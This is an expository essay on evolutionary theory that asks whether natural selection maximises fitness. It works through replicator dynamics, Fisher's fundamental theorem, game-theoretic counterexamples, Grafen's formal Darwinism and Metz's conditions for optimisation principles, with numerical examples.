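Birch explains in *Fitness maximization* that none of these claims implies another. For example, selection might always push a population uphill but leave it stuck partway up a slope, or every peak might be an equilibrium that selection does not tend to reach.

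### Types that copy themselves exactly

Both claims about mean fitness are true in the simplest case, where each type breeds true and keeps a constant fitness. The mean fitness F is the sum of the terms p_i f_i. The f_i don't change, so F changes only through the frequencies, and the replicator equation gives

dF/dt = Σ f_i dp_i/dt = Σ p_i f_i(f_i − F) = Σ p_i f_i² − F².

The last expression is the average of the squared fitnesses minus the square of the average, which is the variance of fitness. A variance is never negative, so the mean never falls. It stops rising only when all the remaining types are equally fit. In the three-type example from the first section, the mean initially rises at 0.118 per unit of time. The rate reaches 0.66 at time 2, when all three types are common, and falls to 0.07 by time 5, when nearly the whole population is type C.

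*Cumulants, Moments and Selection* (2025) points out that when generations are separate and fitness is the number of offspring, mean fitness rises each generation by the variance divided by the mean. In the example, with 1, 2 and 3 offspring per head, the variance is 0.118 and the mean is 1.11, so the mean rises by 0.106 to 1.216 in one generation. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) shows that without mutation the mean in such a model rises until only the fittest of the original types remain. For finite populations, *A stochastic field theory for the evolution of quantitative traits* (2024) adds several terms to the variance, including a systematic effect of random births and deaths that shrinks as the population grows.

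### One gene with two versions

Sexual organisms don't copy themselves exactly, because each parent passes on only half of its genes. Sickle-cell anaemia is the standard example. In regions with malaria, people with two copies of the sickle-cell allele have a severe anaemia, but people with one copy (heterozygotes) are resistant to malaria. Suppose that fitness is 0.9 with no copies, 1 with one copy and 0.2 with two. If p is the frequency of the normal allele and people mate at random, the mean fitness is

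w = 0.9p² + 2p(1 − p) + 0.2(1 − p)².

Bourrat (2020), in *Adaptation, Local Frequency-Dependent and Global Frequency-Independent Selection*, derives the change in p over one generation, a result known as Wright's formula:

Δp = [p(1 − p)/2w] × dw/dp.

The factor in brackets is positive whenever both alleles are present, so the normal allele becomes more common exactly when an increase in its frequency would raise mean fitness. If the two alleles start out equally common, the mean is 0.775. One generation of selection raises p from 0.5 to 0.613 and the mean to 0.843. The population stops changing at p = 8/9, where the mean is about 0.911. If p starts at 0.99, where the mean is 0.902, p falls to 8/9 and the mean rises to the same value.

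Wright's formula gives the direction of a step but doesn't rule out a step large enough to overshoot the peak. Mathematicians proved in 1959 that no step overshoots the peak, however many alleles one locus (the position of a gene on a chromosome) has. MAX-A and MAX-B therefore both hold in this model, given random mating, constant fitness for each genotype and selection that acts only through survival.

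MAX-C fails in the same model. At the peak, 79% of people are born with a fitness of 0.9, about 20% with a fitness of 1 and just over 1% with a fitness of 0.2. A population of only heterozygotes would have a mean fitness of 1, but only half of their children would be heterozygotes, so the mean would drop to 0.775 in the next generation.

### Two genes

The result for one locus doesn't extend to two. *The Effect of Epistasis in the Standard Two-Locus Model* (Deakin, 1973) summarises three negative results that the statistician Patrick Moran proved about this model in 1964. Mean fitness doesn't depend on the allele frequencies alone. The states in which a population stops changing need not be peaks of mean fitness, or even points where its slope is zero. Mean fitness can also fall from one generation to the next.

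Recombination can lower a population's mean fitness, as a simplified case shows. Suppose each organism has one copy of each of two genes, with versions A or a of one and B or b of the other. The matched combinations, AB and ab, have a fitness of 1, and the mismatched ones, Ab and aB, have a fitness of 0.5. A population that is half AB and half ab has a mean fitness of 1. If the organisms mate at random and recombination shuffles their genes freely, half of all matings pair AB with ab, and half of the offspring of those matings are mismatched. A quarter of the next generation therefore has a fitness of 0.5, and the mean falls to 0.875.

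Selection then removes some of the mismatched organisms, but recombination keeps producing more. The mean falls to 0.839 in the following generation and eventually settles at 0.820, although every allele has had a frequency of 50% throughout. (This balance is delicate, because a slight excess of A and B would grow until everyone was AB.)

Birch attributes the fall in mean fitness to epistasis, where a gene's effect on fitness depends on which other genes accompany it. An allele can spread because its present carriers do well, then harm their offspring when recombination places it with less favourable genes. In such models, the fall could still be blamed on recombination, with selection alone raising mean fitness. But when fitness depends on the frequencies of the types, selection alone can lower it.

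### Selection that lowers the mean

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Suppose that two cooperators get 3 each, two defectors get 1 each, and a defector who meets a cooperator gets 5 while the cooperator gets 0. Suppose also that organisms that cooperate and organisms that defect meet in random pairs, and that each type grows at a rate equal to its average payoff. If a share x of the population cooperates, cooperators grow at 3x and defectors at 1 + 4x. Defectors always grow faster, by 1 + x, so they take over. As they do, mean fitness, 1 + 3x − x², falls steadily from 3 to 1.

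Both types breed true and the model has no recombination, mutation or drift, so selection alone drives the population to its lowest possible mean fitness. This contradicts both MAX-A and MAX-B, because a population of defectors is stable but isn't at a global or local peak. Birch reports that models with frequency dependence can have stable equilibria at fitness minima, and that at some of these the population splits into diverging branches.

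Bourrat makes the same point with the hawk-dove game, in which doves share a resource and hawks fight over it. If the resource is worth 2 and two hawks who meet get −1 each, hawks spread through a population of doves until they make up half of it, and the average payoff falls from 1 to 0.5. Such cases are probably common in nature. Following the biologist John Maynard Smith, Bourrat lists disease, predation, resource use and behavioural differences as typical sources of frequency dependence.

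Bourrat nevertheless tries to restore the link between selection and improvement by changing the population under study. Within one local population, a type's fitness depends on the mix of types present. Its average fitness over a very large number of local populations with different mixes is nearly constant, so selection among types in this "global population" should raise mean fitness. This may help to explain why complex adaptations exist, but it doesn't make MAX-B true of the local populations in which organisms meet and compete.

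### Fisher's fundamental theorem

People who think of selection as hill-climbing have often cited the geneticist R. A. Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection, published in 1930. It states that the rate of increase in fitness equals the "genetic variance in fitness". For four decades most readers took this to describe the whole change in mean fitness, but the prisoner's dilemma is a counterexample to the theorem under that reading.

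*The simplest formal argument for fitness optimization* (Grafen 2008) describes how expert opinion on Fisher's fundamental theorem changed between two editions of a standard textbook by the mathematician Warren Ewens. In 1979 Ewens took the theorem to mean that mean fitness never decreases, and denied that this was true. By 2004 he had separated this "mean fitness increase theorem", which holds only in special circumstances, from Fisher's own theorem, which holds very generally. Fisher himself had constructed an example in which mean fitness falls, and he objected when his rival Sewall Wright read the theorem as a claim that populations climb peaks of mean fitness.

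The modern reading comes from a 1972 paper by George Price, which Ewens later developed. On this reading the theorem is exact, but it concerns only part of the change in mean fitness. Isolating that part takes three steps:

- Fit a straight line to the fitnesses of the organisms in the present population, using the number of copies of each allele that they carry. The slope for an allele is its average effect, which is roughly the change in fitness from one extra copy.
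- Let selection change the allele frequencies.
- Calculate how much mean fitness would have changed if the average effects had stayed the same.

Fisher's partial change always equals the additive genetic variance, which is the part of the variance in fitness that the straight line accounts for. If generations are separate, this variance is divided by the mean fitness. In the sickle-cell example with both alleles at 50%, the average effect of the normal allele is 0.35 and the additive variance is 0.061, so the partial change is 0.061/0.775 = 0.079. The actual rise is only 0.068, because the average effect falls from 0.35 to 0.25 as the normal allele spreads. At equilibrium the average effect and the additive variance are both zero, although people still differ in fitness.

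For types that breed true, Baez gets the same split from the product rule of calculus:

dF/dt = Σ f_i dp_i/dt + Σ p_i df_i/dt.

The first sum is the variance in fitness, exactly as in the case of constant fitnesses. The second is the effect of changes in the fitnesses themselves. In the prisoner's dilemma, the second sum always outweighs the first:

| Share of cooperators | Mean fitness | Variance (Fisher's part) | Effect of changing fitnesses | Total rate of change |
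|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.89 | +0.32 | −0.53 | −0.21 |
| 50% | 2.25 | +0.56 | −1.31 | −0.75 |
| 10% | 1.29 | +0.11 | −0.39 | −0.28 |

The theorem supports MAX-B only if Fisher's part is the part due to natural selection. Birch argues that it isn't. Selection makes defectors more common, which lowers both types' payoffs, so selection is responsible for both columns. The philosopher Samir Okasha has suggested a weaker reading, on which Fisher's part is the effect that selection would have in a constant environment. This requires an allele's "environment" to include all the other genes in the population. Birch replies that selection can't act while that environment stays constant, because it acts by changing gene frequencies. The weaker reading therefore adds nothing to the result that mean fitness rises when genes don't interact and fitness doesn't depend on frequency.

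Grafen (2020), in *A simple completion of Fisher’s fundamental theorem of natural selection*, defends Fisher. Darwin claimed that selection is a process of improvement, and to state that claim mathematically we need some way to separate selection from everything else that happens to a population. Critics of Fisher's way, Grafen complains, have not offered another. Fisher also never meant his theorem to be the whole story. Ten pages later in the same book, he gave an equation for the total:

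dM/dt = W − D − M/C.

Here M is mean fitness, W is the additive genetic variance, D is the rate at which the environment deteriorates, and M/C represents crowding. If D equals W and M is zero, selection keeps improving the population but mean fitness does not change. Grafen derives a more detailed version with two further terms. One is for mutation, which lowers mean fitness by spreading a trait around its best value, and the other is for selection, which raises mean fitness by narrowing that spread. He concludes that Fisher's part captures only directional selection and leaves out this narrowing.

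Frank (2026), in *Causal attribution by the chain rule*, compares Fisher's approach to isolating gravity as a force, even though the path of a falling body also depends on friction and its starting point. He thinks the dispute has no resolution, since some people find it misleading to isolate a force from its system and others find it useful. That seems right about the word "cause", but the question about hill-climbing has an answer whichever view one takes. Someone who knows only that Fisher's part is +0.56 can't tell whether mean fitness is rising or falling, just as someone who knows only the force of gravity can't tell whether a balloon is going up. Steinar Engen and Bernt-Erik Sæther similarly conclude, in work summarised by Diamant in *Evolutionary and Ecological Processes Determining the Properties of the G Matrix*, that biologists can't use the theorem to infer how fast a population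 will respond to a changing environment, because drift, mutation and environmental fluctuations also affect fitness.

MAX-B also fails for inclusive fitness, which counts effects on relatives. In 1964 William Hamilton argued that selection always increases average inclusive fitness. Lehmann and Rousset (2014), in *Fitness, inclusive fitness, and optimization*, show that this result also describes a partial change. For example, a selfish mutant might raise its own fecundity (the number of young it produces) by 10% and lower its neighbours' by 30%, where neighbours have a relatedness of one quarter. The mutant's inclusive fitness effect is 0.10 − 0.25 × 0.30 = +0.025, so it spreads. As it takes over, Hamilton's average inclusive fitness rises from 1 to 1.025, while actual fecundity falls from 1 to 0.8.

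### Organisms that act as if maximising

Grafen argues that mean fitness was the wrong quantity to consider. When biologists call an eye or a foraging strategy optimal, they compare it with others the animal could have had. A population's mean fitness depends on gene frequencies, which no individual animal has or chooses. Behavioural ecologists instead treat an organism as if it chose the feasible phenotype with the highest fitness, without assuming that it deliberates.

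This change of subject deals with the prisoner's dilemma. In a population of defectors, each organism gets 1, and one that cooperated would get 0. Each does the best it can given what the others do, so the population is at a Nash equilibrium. This is compatible with MAX-C, which doesn't require the population as a whole to do well. Conversely, a population of cooperators has the highest possible mean fitness, although each would gain by defecting. Okasha and Paternotte (2014) conclude from such games, in *Adaptation, Fitness and the Selection-Optimality Links*, that individual and mean fitness maximisation are separate topics.

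The sickle-cell equilibrium is harder to reconcile with MAX-C, because most people in that equilibrium are not at the optimum. The biologist Peter Hammerstein answers with his streetcar theory, which compares an evolving population to a streetcar that makes several temporary stops before it reaches a final one. The positions of the temporary stops depend on genetic details, and the final stop depends mainly on which phenotypes do best. The sickle-cell equilibrium is a temporary stop. Suppose a mutation produced a third allele that gave its carriers a fitness of 1 whatever their other allele was. The population's mean fitness is 0.911, so the new allele's frequency would grow by nearly 10% per generation while it was rare, and it would eventually take over.

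On this theory the final stop is a Nash equilibrium, so MAX-C is true of the long run. But the argument shows only what a final stop must be like if there is one, and a population may never get there, since the required mutation may not arise. Ilan Eshel and Marcus Feldman, who proved related results, add that selection on the trait must stay the same while the population moves slowly from one stop to the next. For instance, they expect populations in a newly colonised habitat to be near a short-term equilibrium, not a long-term one. Birch also points out that, on this theory, much of the credit belongs to mutation, since selection alone would leave the population at its first stop.

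For the same reason, the theory doesn't establish MAX-D. Okasha and Paternotte note that even without genetic obstacles, a population doesn't necessarily move towards a state that would be stable if it got there. The toxin-making bacteria of the previous section are an extreme case, because the population cycles through the same three types without reaching an endpoint.

### Grafen's links

Alan Grafen began the Formal Darwinism project in 1999 to prove a connection between selection and individual optimisation without relying on mutation. He starts from the Price equation and an optimisation programme. The Price equation relates the change in a gene's frequency to the covariance between carrying the gene and leaving offspring. The optimisation programme is a set of possible phenotypes and a function that scores them. Grafen looks for a scoring function for which statements about changes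 in gene frequency and statements about optimal phenotypes imply each other.

Two definitions connect the two sides. There is "scope for selection" if some possible gene would be expected to change in frequency, and the possible genes include imaginary ones that we could assign to organisms at will. There is "potential for positive selection" if some phenotype in the set would spread if it were introduced. Birch lists the four links that Grafen proved in 2002:

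1. If every organism is optimal, there is neither scope for selection nor potential for positive selection.
2. If all organisms are equally suboptimal, there is no scope, but there is potential.
3. If organisms differ in their scores, there is scope, and every gene changes in frequency by its covariance with the score.
4. If there is neither scope nor potential, every organism is optimal.

The proofs are short. If every organism is optimal, all have the same score, so no gene can be associated with a higher score and no alternative phenotype could do better. Conversely, suppose no possible gene would change in frequency and no alternative phenotype would spread. All organisms must then have the same score, because otherwise an imaginary gene carried only by those with higher scores would spread. No alternative phenotype can have a higher score, because it would spread, so every organism is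 already optimal.

Grafen uses the same method to find what the score should be when success depends on luck. It is the expected value of relative success, which is an organism's number of offspring divided by the population's average that year. An extra offspring therefore counts for more in a bad year. Among the desert plants of the previous section, if the population's seeds germinate half the time, a rare type with 35% germination has a relative success of 1.985/2.45 = 0.81 in wet years and 0.585/0.45 = 1.3 in dry ones. These average 1.055, so it spreads. A type that always germinates averages only 0.82. The ordinary mean of relative success favours the cautious type here, as the geometric mean of absolute success did.

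The links hold only if inheritance is fair, mutation is absent and all organisms face the same problem. The 2002 version also excludes social interaction and frequency dependence. In 2006 Grafen extended it to social behaviour, with inclusive fitness as the score. Lehmann and Rousset object that this extension requires each organism's behaviour to add or subtract a fixed amount of fitness whatever its partners do. When effects combine in other ways, Lehmann and Rousset can still construct a function that organisms appear to maximise, but it no longer corresponds to anything like a number of offspring.

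### Objections and replies

Critics accept the proofs but dispute their relevance. In the sickle-cell case, no actual gene is changing in frequency at the equilibrium with a mean fitness of 0.911, but by Grafen's definition there is still scope for selection, because an imaginary gene carried only by the heterozygotes would spread. A population of only heterozygotes has neither scope nor potential, because every individual has the best phenotype, but it isn't stable, because the next generation will include homozygotes. Birch concludes that the absence of scope and potential is neither necessary nor sufficient for a stable equilibrium, so the links don't establish MAX-C.

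Okasha and Paternotte argue that ecologists who assume animals are well designed also assume that development allows a wide range of phenotypes and that genetics doesn't stop the best one from taking over. The links support neither of these further assumptions, since they would still hold if genetic obstacles were everywhere and hardly any organism was optimal. Grafen has called cases like sickle-cell anaemia exceptional, but Okasha and Paternotte ask on what basis, given that interactions between genes are common. If the success of ecological research shows that such cases are rare, then that success, rather than the links, justifies assuming that animals are well designed.

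Grafen discussed these cases before his critics did, and later conceded that the way the links hold there seems to contain "an element of evasion". He still maintains that biologists should generally expect something close to fitness maximisation. Birch has since offered a more sympathetic reading. Hammerstein and Grafen both redefine equilibrium to exclude states with suboptimal organisms, Hammerstein by considering the longer term and Grafen by considering phenotypes. A version of MAX-C is true under Grafen's definition, but it remains unclear whether evolving populations tend to reach such equilibria, as ecologists would need them to.

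More recent defences of fitness maximisation make weaker claims. Levin and Grafen (2019), in *Inclusive fitness is an indispensable approximation for understanding organismal design*, accept that nobody can show that inclusive fitness is maximised in a fully general model, but defend the idea as a framework for organising research. *Extending the range of additivity in using inclusive fitness* recommends treating maximisation as a contest between a rare mutant and an established strategy, in which a strategy is stable if no rare mutant spreads better than it does once it is established. A strategy's score then depends on which strategy is already established, so this is maximisation in the same sense as in the prisoner's dilemma.

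The latest defence, *Inclusive fitness and folk inclusive fitness* (Wild and West, 2026), also calls the maximisation of inclusive fitness an approximation, though an "incredibly useful" one. It mainly argues against a rival score, folk inclusive fitness, which doesn't subtract the offspring that an organism has because of others' help. Wild and West require that an organism control any quantity it appears to maximise, and that selection favour genes that increase that quantity. They argue that folk inclusive fitness fails both tests. Suppose an altruist gives up one offspring so that its full siblings, who may carry the same allele, can have 1.5 more between them. By Hamilton's rule the allele declines, because ½ × 1.5 is less than 1. Folk inclusive fitness counts help both when an organism gives it and when it receives it, which makes a net gain of 1.5 − 1 = 0.5 and wrongly implies that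 the allele will spread.

Lutz Fromhage and Michael Jennions, who invented the rival score, propose a correction that compares an organism's score with what it would have been had that organism alone not helped. Wild and West reply that any correct predictions then result from two errors that cancel out. Their two requirements help to choose between candidate scores, but don't show that populations reach the maximum of the chosen score.

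### Doing without a general principle

The philosopher Sahotra Sarkar takes a stronger position than Birch. He denies that we can interpret natural selection as optimising a fitness, or even something correlated with mean fitness, whether or not fitnesses depend on frequency. Moran's results and games like the prisoner's dilemma support this well as a denial of any general principle, but it would be too strong as a claim about every case, because mean fitness does reach a maximum in the three-type and sickle-cell models. Sarkar sees some hope in Eshel and Feldman's work on long-term evolution.

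*The invariance and non-decreasing expectation of an evolutionary path characteristic* (2025) attributes to Fisher the suggestion that populations may have some property more fundamental than mean fitness, and looks for one that never decreases on average when selection is weak. Even if such a property exists, it would not be the fitness that ecologists mean when they call a behaviour optimal.

Ecologists could in principle avoid the problem by modelling the genetics directly, but for most behaviours in most species nobody knows which genes are involved. They therefore rely on what Grafen in 1984 called the phenotypic gambit, the bet that one can understand the evolution of a trait without knowing its genetic basis. *The inclusive fitness controversy* separates two attitudes researchers may have when making this bet. Some study apparent design because it interests them, which is a choice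 of method. Others believe that selection robustly tends to produce optimal organisms, which is a claim about nature that needs evidence about the stability of the environment, the strength of drift and the genetics of the trait.

Birch thinks the bet is a reasonable way to generate hypotheses. Someone who calculates the optimal clutch size for a bird has a specific prediction to test, and it may well be right. But even if the bird's actual clutch size matches the prediction, that alone doesn't show that selection produced it by maximising fitness, because the genetics might just happen to have allowed the optimum in this case.

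## When natural selection has an objective function

Selection has an objective function if it ranks the possible types in the same order whichever type is common. The mathematical biologists Hans Metz, Sido Mylius and Odo Diekmann worked out exactly when such a ranking exists. Their theorem describes evolution over many mutations. Each time, a population of one type settles down, a rare mutant appears, and the mutant either dies out or spreads. The theorem assumes large, well-mixed populations in which offspring inherit their parents' type exactly, so it doesn't cover genetic obstacles like the one in the sickle-cell case.

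### The theorem

As before, ρ(X, E) is the invasion fitness of type X in environment E. The theorem applies only to environments that some resident population can create. E_X is the environment that residents of type X create. A settled population neither grows nor shrinks in the long run, so ρ(X, E_X) = 0.

An optimisation principle is a function ψ that scores each type, such that evolution maximises ψ under every constraint on which types are possible. It must hold under every constraint because otherwise, as Gyllenberg, Metz and Service (2011) point out in *When do optimisation arguments make evolutionary sense?*, we could trivially satisfy the definition by finding the endpoint of evolution first and then picking any function that peaks there.

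Metz and colleagues prove that an optimisation principle exists if and only if some function φ of the environment satisfies

sign ρ(X, E) = sign [ψ(X) + φ(E)].

Organisms and environments may both be complicated, but each must affect whether a type grows through a single number.

To prove the equivalence, first suppose that the formula holds. Residents of type X have zero growth, so φ(E_X) = −ψ(X). The growth of a rare mutant Y among them has the sign of ψ(Y) − ψ(X), so Y spreads exactly when ψ(Y) > ψ(X). For the converse, suppose that ψ is an optimisation principle and allow only two types, X and Y. Maximising ψ gives the right outcome for every such pair only if ψ(Y) − ψ(X) has the sign of Y's growth among residents of type X. Setting φ(E_X) = −ψ(X) turns this condition into the formula.

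Any increasing transformation of ψ works equally well, because only signs matter. Like a search that uses only comparisons, this kind of evolution determines a ranking but not the values of ψ.

The prisoner's dilemma has an objective by this standard if crowding kills cooperators and defectors at the same rate. Defectors then do better whichever type is common, so they score higher, and evolution raises ψ even as the average payoff falls. The hawk-dove game has no objective, because each type does better when rare and so would need a higher score than the other. A rare hawk gets 2 among doves that get 1, and a rare dove gets 0 among hawks that get −1.

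### The worst attainable world

The function φ measures how good an environment is, since raising it can only help a type grow. Because φ(E_X) = −ψ(X), every mutant that takes over with a higher ψ lowers φ. Metz and colleagues call φ a pessimisation principle, or a Verelendungs principle, after the German word for impoverishment. Evolution ends with what Gyllenberg and colleagues call "the worst attainable world" and the type or types that can just cope with it.

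Competition for one nutrient is a simple example. If more of the nutrient helps every type, the winner is the type that can maintain its numbers on the least of it. Once that type has reduced the nutrient to this level, all the others decline.

### When the objective is r or R0

The earlier slow type (0.3 births and 0.1 deaths a year) has the higher R0, and the fast type (0.6 births and 0.3 deaths) has the higher r. They show how much depends on the way crowding acts. Suppose both types are plants, and crowding either spreads a disease that adds the same amount to every plant's death rate or creates shade that kills the same share of every plant's seedlings.

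If slow residents spread disease, their population grows until the disease adds 0.2 to the yearly death rate, and then stops growing. Fast plants, while rare, then increase at a rate of 0.6 − 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1 a year. If slow residents cast shade instead, their population grows until only a third of seedlings survive. Rare fast plants then decline at a rate of 0.1 a year, because each produces 0.2 surviving seedlings a year and their death rate is 0.3. The table gives all four combinations.

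| Slow residents cause | Fast residents cause | Growth of a rare fast type | Growth of a rare slow type | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| disease | disease | +0.1 | −0.1 | fast type wins; the objective is r |
| shade | shade | −0.1 | +0.05 | slow type wins; the objective is R0 |
| disease | shade | +0.1 | +0.05 | both persist; no objective |
| shade | disease | −0.1 | −0.1 | whichever came first stays; no objective |

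The first two rows satisfy the theorem's condition, and in each the winner is the type that makes the environment worse. Fast plants raise the extra death rate to 0.3, and slow plants reduce seedling survival to a third, compared with a half under fast plants. The last two rows fail the condition because the environment varies in two ways, and no single number measures how good it is for both types.

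In general, evolution maximises r if every environment that residents can create ranks the types by r in the same order. This is guaranteed when the environment acts by adding the same death rate for every individual. Evolution maximises R0 under the same condition, with the types ranked by R0 instead. That condition holds, for example, when the environment affects one stage of life and the evolving trait affects another.

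The objective can depend on how crowding affects the animal, and it can be something other than r or R0. Metz and colleagues consider an animal that matures at age T and then produces young at a rate of T − 1, so maturing later raises its birth rate but also its risk of dying before it breeds. Suppose juveniles and adults both die at a rate of 0.25 when uncrowded. If crowding lowers the birth rate, evolution maximises R0 and the animal matures at age 5. If crowding adds equally to all death rates, evolution maximises r and the animal matures at about 3.1. If crowding kills only juveniles, evolution maximises [ln(T − 1) − ln 0.25]/T and the animal matures at about 2.4. The animal's biology is the same in all three cases, so studying the animal alone would not reveal the objective.

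Metz, Mylius and Diekmann (2008), in *Even in the odd cases when evolution optimizes*, compare six kinds of crowding in this model and conclude that an optimisation principle is a technical aid with "in general no further biological relevance". That conclusion is harsh, because the principle does predict the endpoint, but it is a fair warning against treating ψ as a natural measure of quality.

Such principles also seem to be rare. Rueffler, Metz and Van Dooren note in *What life cycle graphs can tell about the evolution of life histories* (2012) that most forms of population regulation rule them out. Gyllenberg and colleagues suspect that these principles are common in textbooks only because modellers like simple mathematics.

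Gyllenberg and colleagues argue that optimality models in ecology often predict well because the type at an evolutionary endpoint has the highest invasion fitness in the environment it creates. An ecologist who measures that environment and calculates the best clutch size for it can get the right answer even if natural selection has no objective function. But the calculation takes the environment as given. It can't predict how a fish stock will evolve under new fishing rules, because the evolving fish will also change their environment.

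### Rock, paper, scissors

Natural selection may have no objective function even when every pair of types has a clear winner. Male side-blotched lizards in California have orange, blue or yellow throats. According to the University of California, Santa Cruz (UCSC 2010), each colour's mating strategy beats one of the others and loses to the third. Orange males take territory from blue males. Blue males guard their mates closely enough to keep yellow males away. Yellow males, which look like females, sneak into the large territories of orange males and mate there. An objective function would have to score orange above blue, blue above yellow and yellow above orange, which is impossible.

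One such cycle is enough to prove that a model has no optimisation principle. The toxin-making bacteria described earlier form another. Metz and Geritz (2016), in *Frequency dependence 3.0*, also give a converse, which Gyllenberg and Service proved in 2011. If every pair of types has a clear winner or is exactly tied, and there are no cycles, even ones that include ties, then an objective exists. (The proof also requires invasion fitness to change continuously with the traits.)

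Real lizards don't breed true, although the theorem assumes they do. In *The genetics, evolution, and maintenance of a biological rock-paper-scissors game*, Corl, Guzman and colleagues (2026) traced the three colours to two alleles, not the three that biologists had proposed. One allele's effect is plastic, meaning that it depends on more than the genes. A full model of the lizards would have to include this and still explain why each colour's success depends on which of the others is common.

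A population in such a game need not cycle for ever. *Momentum Accelerates Evolutionary Dynamics* (Harper and Safyan, 2020) applies the replicator equation to a simple version. If a win adds as much to a type's payoff as a loss subtracts, the shares of the three types circle endlessly around equal thirds. If a win adds 2 and a loss subtracts 1, the shares spiral inwards, and selection steadily reduces a measure of the population's distance from equal thirds. But that measure describes the whole population and does not score any type above another.

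A new type can also end a stalemate among existing types. *Adaptive spread of a sexually selected syndrome eliminates an ancient color polymorphism* (Uller et al., 2026) describes European wall lizards in which three colours had coexisted for about a million years until a white-throated form began to displace them. If a fourth type beats all three members of a cycle, evolution can stop at that type, although no function ranks all four.

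### A test for slopes

When traits vary continuously and mutations are small, we can look for an objective function in the slopes of invasion fitness. Each trait has one slope, and together the slopes give the direction in which selection pushes a population.

For example, suppose that animals of one species differ in aggression x and vigilance y, both measured from some middle value. Selection favours vigilance when the neighbours are aggressive, and aggression when they are unwary. Let the slope be −y for aggression and x for vigilance. An aggressive population at (1, 0) then becomes more vigilant, which puts aggression at a disadvantage. Once aggression has declined, vigilance is wasted effort and declines too, after which selection favours aggression again. If mutation supplies equal variation in both traits, the population moves round a circle back to (1, 0).

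If the slopes come from a height function, adding them up along a path gives the total rise in height. Here the slope along the circle is 1 everywhere and the circle is 6.28 units long, so the population would return to its starting point 6.28 units higher. That is impossible, because a function has only one value at each point. Calculus gives a quicker test. If the slopes are the gradient of some function, the slope for x changes with y at the same rate as the slope for y changes with x. In this example the two rates are −1 and +1, so no such function exists.

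The exact condition is slightly weaker. Metz and Geritz show that where an optimisation principle exists, the slopes of invasion fitness point in the same direction as the gradient of ψ but may differ from it in length. We may therefore multiply the slopes at each point by any positive factor before applying the test. No such factor makes the example pass, because selection pushes the population forward all the way round the circle.

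A similar test explains why mean fitness rises in the sickle-cell model. Each allele's fitness depends on the frequencies of both alleles. The sickle-cell allele's frequency has the same effect on the normal allele's fitness as the normal allele's frequency has on the sickle-cell allele's fitness, because both effects come from the fitness of people with one copy of each. Harper and Safyan note that when such effects are linear and symmetric, the replicator equation follows the gradient of mean fitness if we measure distances between populations in a particular way. In rock-paper-scissors, the effects have opposite signs because one type's win is the other's loss.

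### Climbing to a fitness minimum

Selection on a single trait can lack an objective function, even though a single trait always passes the test for slopes. It passes because any continuous slope along a line is the slope of some function.

Suppose that birds with beak size x eat seeds of a matching size, that medium seeds are the most plentiful, and that birds compete most with others whose beaks are like their own. If beak size 0 matches the medium seeds, the habitat can support a number of birds K(x) proportional to e^(−x²/8). A rare type y among residents of type x then grows at

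s(y, x) = 1 − e^(−(y − x)²/2) × K(x)/K(y).

Among residents with a beak size of 1, mutants at 0.9 increase in number at a rate of 0.028, while mutants at 1.1 decline at 0.021. The population therefore evolves towards 0 in small steps, but once it gets there, 0 is the beak size with the lowest fitness. Mutants at 0.1 and −0.1 both increase, at about 0.004, because they escape some of the competition for medium seeds. Birds with a beak size of 1, which lost to those at 0.9 earlier, now increase at 0.31.

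The slope of invasion fitness is −x/4 in this model, which is also the slope of −x²/8. That function peaks at 0, so it correctly predicts where small steps lead, but it wrongly implies that the residents there can resist invasion. Biologists call such a point an evolutionary branching point. Mutants on either side can invade without displacing each other, and the population splits into two types that grow further apart. (In a sexual species, interbreeding can prevent the split unless birds tend to mate with others like themselves.)

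Branching can't happen if there is an objective. If neighbouring types could invade the endpoint, they would have higher scores, and the endpoint would be a low point of ψ that selection moves populations away from. Rohr and Loeuille (2022), in *Effects of evolution on niche displacement and emergent population properties*, show that in standard models of competition, evolution maximises the number of individuals the habitat supports if a type's sensitivity to crowding depends only on its own trait. If that sensitivity depends on the traits of both competitors, as with the birds, evolution generally doesn't maximise abundance, and branching becomes possible.

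A model that narrowly violates the theorem's condition can still behave much as if it had an objective. Metz and Geritz prove this for models whose invasion fitness is close, in its values, slopes and curvatures, to that of a model with a well-behaved ψ. Populations then evolve to a point near a peak of ψ, and several types may coexist, but only temporarily. An approximate objective may therefore be enough for many purposes, though researchers still have to show that the real population is close to having one.

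### Small populations and free fitness

In small populations, drift sometimes lets a less fit mutant take over, so average fitness can fall even if every genotype has a constant fitness. In 1988 the biologist Yoh Iwasa described a quantity he called free fitness, which rises in spite of drift. Guy Sella and Aaron Hirsh developed the idea in 2005.

Suppose that mutations are so rare that each one either takes over or disappears before the next arises. The population then has a single genotype nearly all the time and occasionally jumps to another. Let p_i be the probability that it currently has genotype i, whose fitness is f_i. If mutation is equally likely in both directions between any two genotypes, free fitness is

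G = Σ p_i ln f_i − (1/ν) Σ p_i ln p_i,

where ν is about twice the effective population size in the version that *Mount Fuji’s stubby peak* gives. The first sum is the expected log fitness. The rest is the entropy of the probabilities divided by ν. Entropy is zero when one genotype is certain and highest when all are equally likely, so here it measures uncertainty about which genotype the population has, and not diversity within the population.

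In the long run, p_i becomes proportional to f_i raised to the power ν. The gap between G and its maximum is 1/ν times a standard measure of how far the current probabilities are from their long-run values. For any process that jumps at random with fixed probabilities, this measure never increases, so G never falls. The name comes from an analogy with free energy in physics. As *Mutation Bias Favors Protein Folding Stability in the Evolution of Small Populations* explains, log fitness corresponds to minus the energy and population size to the inverse of temperature.

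For example, suppose one genotype has a fitness of 1.01 and 99 others have a fitness of 1. If ν is twice the population size, the long-run probability that the population is at the best genotype is as follows.

| Population size | Probability of the best genotype |
|---|---|
| 100 | 7% |
| 250 | 59% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% |

If a population of 100 starts at the best genotype, its expected log fitness falls from 0.0100 to 0.0007, but the entropy term rises from 0 to 0.0226, so free fitness increases from 0.010 to 0.023. Drift favours the other 99 genotypes because there are more of them. Real genes show the same effect, since many DNA sequences can produce the same phenotype. *A coarse-grained biophysical model of sequence evolution* describes the resulting bias towards phenotypes that more sequences produce.

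The result requires mutations to be rare, meaning that the mutation rate per base times the number of bases times the population size must be much less than 1. For a gene of 1,000 bases and a mutation rate of one in 100 million per base, this product is 0.01 in a population of a thousand but 100 in a population of ten million. The result also requires mutation to be reversible, meaning that without selection each change would eventually happen as often as its reverse. *From biophysics to evolutionary genetics* shows that this balance still holds when selection is added. If mutation favours some genotypes, the entropy term must measure departures from the probabilities that mutation alone would produce.

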